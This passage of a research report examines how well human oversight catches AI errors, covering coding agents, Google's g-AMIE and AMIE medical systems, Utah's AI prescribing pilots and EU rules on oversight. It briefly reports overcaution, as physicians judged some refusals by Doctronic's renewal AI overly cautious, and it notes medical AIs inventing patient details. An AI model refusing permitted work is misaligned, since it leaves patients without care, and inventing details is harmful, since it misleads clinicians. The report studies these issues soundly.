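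Visible activity was also a poor guide to how well participants reviewed the code. They did something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In another five, participants tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. One participant explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

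Participants produced output that exposed the defect in 35 tasks but recognised what it meant in only 30, and in four of those 30 they failed to repair the code. A reviewer therefore needs to think of what might be wrong, find a test that would show it, understand the result and make the correction. Requiring everyone to run more tests helps with only some of these steps.

Counting clicks and keystrokes could reward the wrong behaviour, because people who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task on average, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but the recordings can't confirm that. Neither eye-tracking glasses nor a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures gave a reliable sign that someone was about to miss a defect.

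The confidence rating also differs from trust in the agent, because participants gave it after doing their own checks. Someone can distrust an agent, test its code and become confident in the result. An earlier study, *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (Qian and Wexler, 2024), had 76 software engineers take a programming exam with and without Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. It measured trust both through the engineers' own reports and by observing what they did with Bard's answers, which this report calls reliance. The engineers relied on Bard more as the exam went on and showed signs of automation complacency. The effect on trust depended partly on which measure the researchers used.

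### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

An interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said that finding an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests that such an effect may be short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

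This would fit the flight-simulator finding that people check less after a system has worked well, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). But 11 tasks from six people are weak evidence. If two more of the defects had been fixed, the rate would have been 27%. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 41%.

The counts are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, the paper says that 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure were fixed. That would be 14 fixes, but the two groups' counts of 12 and one add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's fix rate doubles to 18%.

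Participants also did no better overall after a visible failure. They fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after. The researchers call the result suggestive. A proper test would assign many more people to review one, two or five correct pieces of code between a visible failure and the next silent defect, and would use the same defect in each group.

The experiment used only short functions and planted defects, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. In a real project, a reviewer may know the code better and care more about the result, but the changes are much larger. Every participant was responsible for reviewing the finished code, so the experiment doesn't show whether approving a plan or checking a sample would have let more defects through.

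### The time that review takes

Five extra minutes on each of 20 changes would take an hour and 40 minutes of a reviewer's day. Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether an agent still saves time after that, as a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

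The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

Review accounted for only part of the extra time. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or roughly 11 of the 119 minutes. If they had skipped this work and nothing else had changed, the job would still have taken about 108 minutes. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

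The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and its result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. The ten developers who returned from the first trial had an 18% speed-up with AI, while the 47 new participants had a 4% speed-up, which could easily be due to chance. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment underestimates its benefit.

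An outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives this explanation some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all the tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. An experiment that loses many tasks of the second kind will underestimate how useful AI is.

METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

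METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a minor dashboard. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so the threefold figure is better evidence of how people feel about AI than of how much faster they work.

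None of these figures measures how many defects remained in the code. A developer who stops reviewing will finish sooner and may look more productive until someone has to fix the mistakes.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

Faster coding does not speed up the rest of a software project. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and an agent halves that, the project takes 85 hours. If people then need another 15 hours to review code they didn't write, the total is back to 100.

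*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, takes this argument further. It predicts that the queue of code waiting for review will grow until it limits how fast a company can deliver software. It also predicts that reviewers will approve changes because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful scrutiny takes too much effort. On this view, a company that keeps human review loses the time that AI saved without getting a real check on its code. The paper proposes that coding agents take over review, arguing that they already serve all its purposes at least as well as people do.

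The silent-defect experiment supports part of this. Participants missed 61% of the defects, often when the code looked right and had passed its tests. But most of them did more than approve the code, and they fixed 28 defects that the automated tests had missed. Without human review or something to replace it, all 28 would have stayed in the code.

The proposal therefore depends on whether an AI reviewer would catch more. The position paper cites evidence that AI security scanners outperform many human reviewers on standard tests, and Anthropic's automated check stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than its testers did. Neither result shows that an AI reviewer would catch more ordinary defects. A reviewer has to know what the code is supposed to do, and permission checks did badly when the agent's instructions omitted the relevant rule. In the billing task, the written requirements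 mentioned refunds, so an AI reviewer would have had the information it needed. If the finance department alone had known how to treat refunds, the AI reviewer would have had to guess.

A study comparing people with a separate AI reviewer should give both the same code, with the same planted defects, and count false alarms as well as defects caught. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, but this was not such a test because the researchers had instructed that agent to produce the defect.

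Human review also does not always cancel out the gains. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, Google reports that agents and developers working together completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. A single project chosen by the company is weak evidence about the average project, and migrations may be easier to test than new features because the old program shows what the new one should do.

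### How much human review remains

According to the same article, AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. If the amount of code per developer had stayed the same, each developer would now be reviewing three times as much AI-written code as in 2024. Google does not say how long developers spend on these reviews or how many defects they catch.

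Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to a figure from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

The 88% measures human involvement, not review. A developer can redirect an agent halfway through and then accept the code unread, or read every line of a change that the agent completed without help. Some of the 88% may therefore have gone unreviewed, and some of the remaining 12% may have been reviewed. The figure also describes only one laboratory, whose staff know more about AI than most programmers.

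Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they reviewed an agent's code by comparing it with the requirements, and 56% by inspecting the diff, which shows the changed lines. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. So for most of them, the person who gave the agent the task was also the main safeguard against its mistakes.

Developers adjust how they review AI-written code. When a pull request contained a lot of it, 57% paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it roughly as they would any other. Smaller changes should be easier to read, but they can still contain silent defects. Those in the experiment were in single short functions, and one was caused by a single character.

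## Doctors who sign off on an AI assistant's work

A company can often fix faulty code after releasing it, but a patient may act on bad medical advice the same day. One solution is to have an AI interview the patient and a physician approve any advice before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with Google's g-AMIE system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*.

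g-AMIE is a version of AMIE, Google's AI for medical conversations. It asks patients about their symptoms and history in a text chat, but it must not give individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. A second AI checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary before the patient sees it. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

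The physician therefore approves the advice before it takes effect but reviews the interview only after it has finished. If g-AMIE writes something it shouldn't during the interview, the physician finds out too late to stop it.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a physician's supervision. Each human group had 20 members, who worked under the same rule as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message.

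Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate panel of physicians rated the results, and an AI model graded the diagnoses against the known answers. The last row of the table is calculated from the reported share of cases in which editing brought no improvement.

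| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule against advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overseeing physician rated the experience fair or better | 80% | 75% | 65% |
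| Physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

g-AMIE's compliance differed from that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by one consultation. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. By contrast, one early-career physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that blood tests were needed to adjust the dose before the overseeing physician had agreed.

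The boundary between information and advice is vague, and only one evaluator judged each consultation. When three people labelled replies from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed about 80% of the time. Evaluators judged that g-AMIE gave definite advice in none of the 60 consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in three, and the early-career physicians in nine. g-AMIE's record came from its instructions and the automated check on every reply, not from the overseeing physicians, who saw each transcript only afterwards.

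### What the overseeing physicians changed

All three groups had the same kind of supervision, so comparing them shows which group did better work under it but not how much the supervision helped. The change in quality between the original and edited notes is better evidence of supervision's effect.

By that measure, the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits helped the human groups more often, improving the diagnosis in ten cases for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and in 12 for the early-career physicians. As with the recruiters who overruled good recommendations, review did the most harm where the original work was best. Vedadi and colleagues note that this could partly be regression to the mean, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings and so had more room to fall.

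The physicians' edits to the treatment plans tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The physicians also consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or misremembered. In one note, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The human interviewers made such mistakes at least as often as g-AMIE did.

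The ratings may not have captured the purpose of some edits. Physicians shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and added advice on when to seek more urgent care. An evaluator looking for a complete explanation could rate the shorter note lower even if a busy colleague would prefer it.

The acceptance rate in the table makes the review look better than it was. The physicians sent 93% of g-AMIE's messages, but the evaluators considered the physicians' final decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43% of cases, the evaluators thought the message had not been edited appropriately, and in the remaining 7% they thought there was not enough information to decide. A hospital that tracked only the share of drafts its doctors approved would miss this problem.

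The study had no planted errors, so it doesn't give a detection rate. It also cannot show what happens when an overseeing physician reviews dozens of these notes in a day.

### Review time and preference

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full text consultation. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take 12, and a physician could handle five patients an hour instead of three. But the 7% of patients whose message the physician did not accept would still need a 20-minute consultation, which reduces the figure to about 4.5 patients an hour.

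The consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE, so differences between the two studies may account for some of the saving. Physicians in that study also had to type to their patients, so a comparison with ordinary spoken appointments might give a different result.

Overseeing g-AMIE took slightly longer than overseeing the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. The physicians still preferred overseeing g-AMIE, although its lead over the nurse practitioners and physician assistants was not statistically significant. These ratings describe the experience of reviewing, not trust in g-AMIE. In interviews, the physicians said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort and that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

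### Why the workflow favours the AI

Vedadi and colleagues, whose study Google's parent company funded, describe the arrangement as "fundamentally an AI-centric workflow". Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and physicians in independent practice usually share it with the patient. The early-career physicians had to suppress this habit in a typed conversation, with no training in the new procedure. AI models can usually follow written instructions without special training and produce long notes with almost no effort. g-AMIE also had a second AI to catch its mistakes before the patient saw them, but the human clinicians had no such help.

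The results are therefore weak evidence that g-AMIE would outperform these clinicians in a normal clinic, and the researchers warn against that interpretation. A fairer comparison would let physicians talk to patients and advise them as usual, then measure the quality of care and the total time each arrangement takes. The finding that edits often failed to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses is less affected, because it compares the AI's work before and after review. But the overseeing physicians were also new to the procedure, and the researchers expect training would help them.

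### AI drafts in the doctor's inbox

Many doctors already review AI-written text when they answer patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In trials at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent. Many doctors felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but that impression is as unreliable as the one METR's programmers had about their speed.

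Frequent editing doesn't prove that doctors catch the errors that matter. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, so a doctor could cut two polite sentences and leave a wrong dose in place, and the draft would still count as supervised if supervision is measured by edit rate.

Some mistakes also depend on facts outside the draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages sent to paediatricians from teenage patients' accounts. Parents or other adults had written some of these messages, and GPT-4 correctly identified the writer in only 76% of those cases. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor checking the medical content could easily miss that a reply meant for a 16-year-old is about to go to a parent.

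### A physician watching every conversation

Google's researchers also tested AMIE on real patients, with much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a clinic in Boston. Unlike g-AMIE, this version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor.

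A supervising physician followed each chat live on a shared screen. Supervisors were to interrupt if someone was at risk of harm, the chat caused the patient serious distress, they saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. They never had to interrupt a chat. On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient during or after the chat: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

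If 100 conversations had no stops, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such conversations need one. This is because, if each conversation has the same chance *p* of needing a stop, the chance that none of the 100 does is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The estimate also assumes that the supervisors recognised every case that met their criteria. A service with 10,000 such conversations a year could still have up to about 300 that a physician ought to interrupt.

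Even this limit applies only to patients like those in the study, whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster, slightly weaker model after 50 conversations. The second model had 50 conversations without a stop, which is still compatible with a stop rate of almost 6%.

The number of stops measures visible danger rather than accuracy, and AMIE made mistakes even though supervisors never stopped it. Its list of possible diagnoses left out the eventual diagnosis in ten of the 98 cases that the researchers could follow up. No supervisor could have known this at the time, and an incomplete list isn't necessarily dangerous when the patient is about to see a doctor.

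It also doesn't show how closely the supervisors were watching. Their three remarks suggest they were paying attention, but measuring what share of errors they catch would require planting some, which would be unethical in real patients' conversations. Researchers could instead plant errors in a few sessions where an actor plays the patient. The seven supervisors watched an average of about 14 chats each, too few to show whether their attention would decline with routine use.

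This level of supervision saves physicians no time during the chat, because one of them has to watch all of it. It could only save time at the appointment, for which the patient's doctor receives a transcript and summary. But in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either one beforehand. A plan that relies on a second doctor to check the AI's work needs to include time for that check.

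Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after they chatted with AMIE. They filled in the questionnaire after a physician had discussed the conversation with them and corrected any errors, so some of the improvement may reflect confidence in the physician. The study had no group that used AMIE without a supervisor, so its results can't separate confidence in the physician from confidence in the AI.

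### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has allowed two companies to test AI prescribing with supervision that loosens in stages. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules for such tests. Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. Nolla Health's AI, approved in autumn 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne treatments that adults apply to the skin. Nolla's service costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

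The table's information on Nolla comes from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and its information on Doctronic's first two stages comes from Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

| Stage | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines |
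| Second | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | The AI renews, and physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards |
| Third | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians review a random sample |

Reports differ on whether Nolla's second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers 500 more. The accounts of Doctronic's pilot differ in more important ways. According to Healthesystems, the first stage covers 250 patients in total, not 250 requests for each group of medicines. The list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients with one request each would average little more than one case per medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

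Doctronic published results from its first five months, when a physician still had to authorise every renewal. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and declined to renew 28. The reviewing physicians thought about nine of those 28 refusals were overly cautious. They agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI.

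The 97% agreement that Doctronic reports counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The first physician accepted 91%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first did not accept, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and any renewal the first physician wrongly approved went unchecked. Sending a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician would show how often the first approves one wrongly.

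The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions worked for Doctronic and based their judgment on the information the AI had gathered. Some of the medicines, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, are safe only with regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, note that public documents do not show that the system can see a patient's test results. If it can't, a physician who reads only its summary may approve the AI's mistake.

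Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company figures that Nonalgorithmic takes from an investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, unless many people never finished their requests or the two reports count requests differently. The state has started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

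Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious safety incidents, and at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" from the disagreements between the AI and physicians. But physicians were approving every renewal at that point, so the absence of harm is a result of the AI and the physicians together. The next stage removes the physician's approval. The disagreements are better evidence of what would happen then, because each one is a renewal that the AI alone might have sent.

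### What a clean record can hide

Nolla's first stage has the same limitation as the 100 conversations in Boston. Even if the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 patients' prescriptions, up to about 3% of the AI's prescriptions could be unsafe. The table shows how this upper limit falls as the number of cases with no problems found rises.

| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Errors this would mean in 10,000 cases |
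|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |

These limits assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, 100 cases with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The limits also assume that later patients resemble the first ones. A drug interaction that affects one patient in 2,000 will probably not appear in any of the early stages.

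An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for acne creams, since the AI can choose only from approved treatments and does not handle severe cases, but it might not be acceptable for a heart medicine. The number of cases needed before supervision loosens should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

Clinicians are unlikely to agree with Nolla's AI in all 100 cases. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier use. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. The decision to move on has to depend on how serious the disagreements are, and it would be more convincing if the state decided how serious is too serious before seeing the results.

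### Loosening supervision over time

If physicians found problems with 4% of prescriptions in the first stage and 2% in the second, that would not by itself show that the AI works just as well with less supervision, because other things may have changed between the stages. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which refusals physicians considered too cautious, so the AI in the second stage may differ from the one that performed well in the first. The patients may also differ, and the physicians may look less carefully at prescriptions that have already gone out.

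Requiring a clean record before loosening supervision can also make the change look harmful when it had no effect. An AI that makes mistakes in 2% of cases has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. If it then makes two mistakes in the next 100, the looser supervision will seem to have caused them, even though the AI's underlying error rate hasn't changed. The state could avoid both problems by randomly assigning requests in the same weeks to either prior approval or later review.

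Once physicians review only a weekly sample, problems take longer to appear. If the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician reads a random 20, the chance of finding an error each week is about 18%. On average, it would take five or six weeks to find the first, by which time about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A physician who chose the 20 most unusual cases might find errors sooner, but could no longer use the sample to estimate the overall error rate.

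## Whether human overseers secure compliance with rules

Utah's physicians check whether an AI's prescriptions are safe. Lawmakers also require people to oversee AI to protect legal rights, such as the right not to be denied a job or a loan because of sex or nationality. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment to test whether human oversight prevents such discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and at greater length in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

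### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring task, each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not receive gender or nationality.

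In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more. The instructions warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

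Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100, applicants people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
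| Sums done, applicants people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done, applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

People working without AI did no better than random choice, and having an AI did not help. Following its recommendations would have produced better results. However, the table probably overstates how well both AIs performed, because the researchers built them from the same 528 applicants and did not test them on new ones.

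The AI still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, people chose Italians less often. The two accounts differ on how the generic AI affected the preference for women. In the conference paper, it became a bias against women, but in one section of the longer report, it only weakened overall, though it reversed among male professionals.

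Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight may not prevent discrimination, and that the overseers showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow an AI's advice) rather than automation bias. The first conclusion needs qualifying because the experiment had no condition in which the AI decided alone. Suppose the generic AI strongly recommends a man over a woman in 100 pairs. Deciding alone, it would choose 100 men, while overseers who follow strong advice 55% of the time would choose 55. The overseers would remove most of the AI's bias, but only because they largely ignored its advice, and they ignored the fair AI's advice just as often.

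The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that people were equally likely to follow either AI, but omits how rarely they did so. A reader could therefore easily assume that overseers approve whatever the AI suggests.

Some overseers follow an AI even when it is biased. In a University of Washington laboratory experiment, participants' recruitment decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, designed to detect subconscious bias.

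The European experiment also didn't test obedience to a rule. The researchers warned people about the generic AI, but they mention no instruction to avoid discrimination and no penalty for discriminating. Only 17% of the professionals rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant. The professionals might have behaved differently if they had been given an employer's policy and an auditor had checked their choices.

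### What overseers thought their job was

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

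The interviews suggest one reason oversight can fail even when the overseer is paying attention. An overseer who notices that an AI marks down Italians, and believes the employer wants it that way, has no reason to step in, and better explanations or more time per case would not provide one. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, and the researchers deliberately did not count how many held them.

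The interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, people have little idea how they use an AI. In the experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. Users of the generic AI and users of the fair AI rated their systems equally fair, although the instructions said otherwise.

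Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case, because an overseer who picks a German over an Italian can usually point to some other difference between them. If someone chose the German in 55% of evenly matched pairs, it would take about 400 pairs for the pattern to stand out from chance, and each professional in the experiment saw 12. Even a careful overseer would miss the pattern, so an employer has to monitor outcomes across the whole organisation, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend.

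### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending. The European Commission's *Article 14* web page gives the current wording. Providers must supply these systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
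- remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14's duties concern what overseers are able to do, but it doesn't set a detection rate or require evidence that they catch the system's mistakes. The professionals in the experiment were warned about the generic AI and were completely free to override it, which covers much of Article 14's list, yet the AI's bias still affected their choices.

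The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias has some experimental support. Skitka's participants followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about such errors, but they still followed many, so awareness is not a reliable safeguard.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals.

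These rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted an amending law in July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Employment and credit assessment fall under the earlier date, according to the National Law Review. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready.

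The amendment also clarifies the grace period, under which a company that puts a hiring system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Some systems may therefore remain exempt from Article 14 well after 2027. The amendment also changes the training duty, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

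### Green's objection

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it precisely.

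According to Green, all three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most research suggests they can't. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". When officials have real discretion, they often use it badly. London police judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

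Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that oversight is meaningful. Green argues that if an algorithm is bad enough to need frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A target for disagreement could also make decisions worse. Dell'Acqua's recruiters already disagreed with their more accurate AI about a quarter of the time, and most of those disagreements were mistakes.

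Green also argues that lawmakers who believe a person will catch an algorithm's errors may permit one they would otherwise reject. When it then harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision, although the agency's leaders chose the system and the official had little power over it. This part of the argument rests on examples and reasoning. Testing it would require comparing which algorithms agencies adopt, and who is blamed when they fail, with and without an oversight requirement.

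Green would keep people involved but require an agency to first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Article 14 requires a provider to make oversight possible, while Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency by requiring it to show that oversight is effective.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

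The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to have a person in charge, so an overseer could be valuable without ever improving the average decision. A person can stop a process that is going wrong, explain a decision to the family or applicant it affects, and answer for it afterwards. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the correction of bias.

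The reply is stronger if people also catch some errors, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a real case where they did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled reports "mandatory" if they had the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

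The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the algorithm some wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's actual history. The researchers could therefore compare the score screeners saw with the score they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the algorithm's introduction.

Screeners investigated 66% of reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were better at spotting risk the score understated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the screeners had recognised real risk.

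Skitka's students, by contrast, missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce. The screeners probably did better partly because they had to make a decision about every call, so they could not overlook a case just because it had a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the screeners could look up the family's records themselves and had learned the job before the algorithm was introduced. They ask whether screeners hired later would do as well.

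The result has limits. The fault was often mild, and the wrong scores were not randomly assigned, so the affected reports may have differed in other ways. "Wrong" here means different from what the algorithm should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score may misjudge the child's risk. Screeners also investigated more than half of the families given the mandatory label by mistake.

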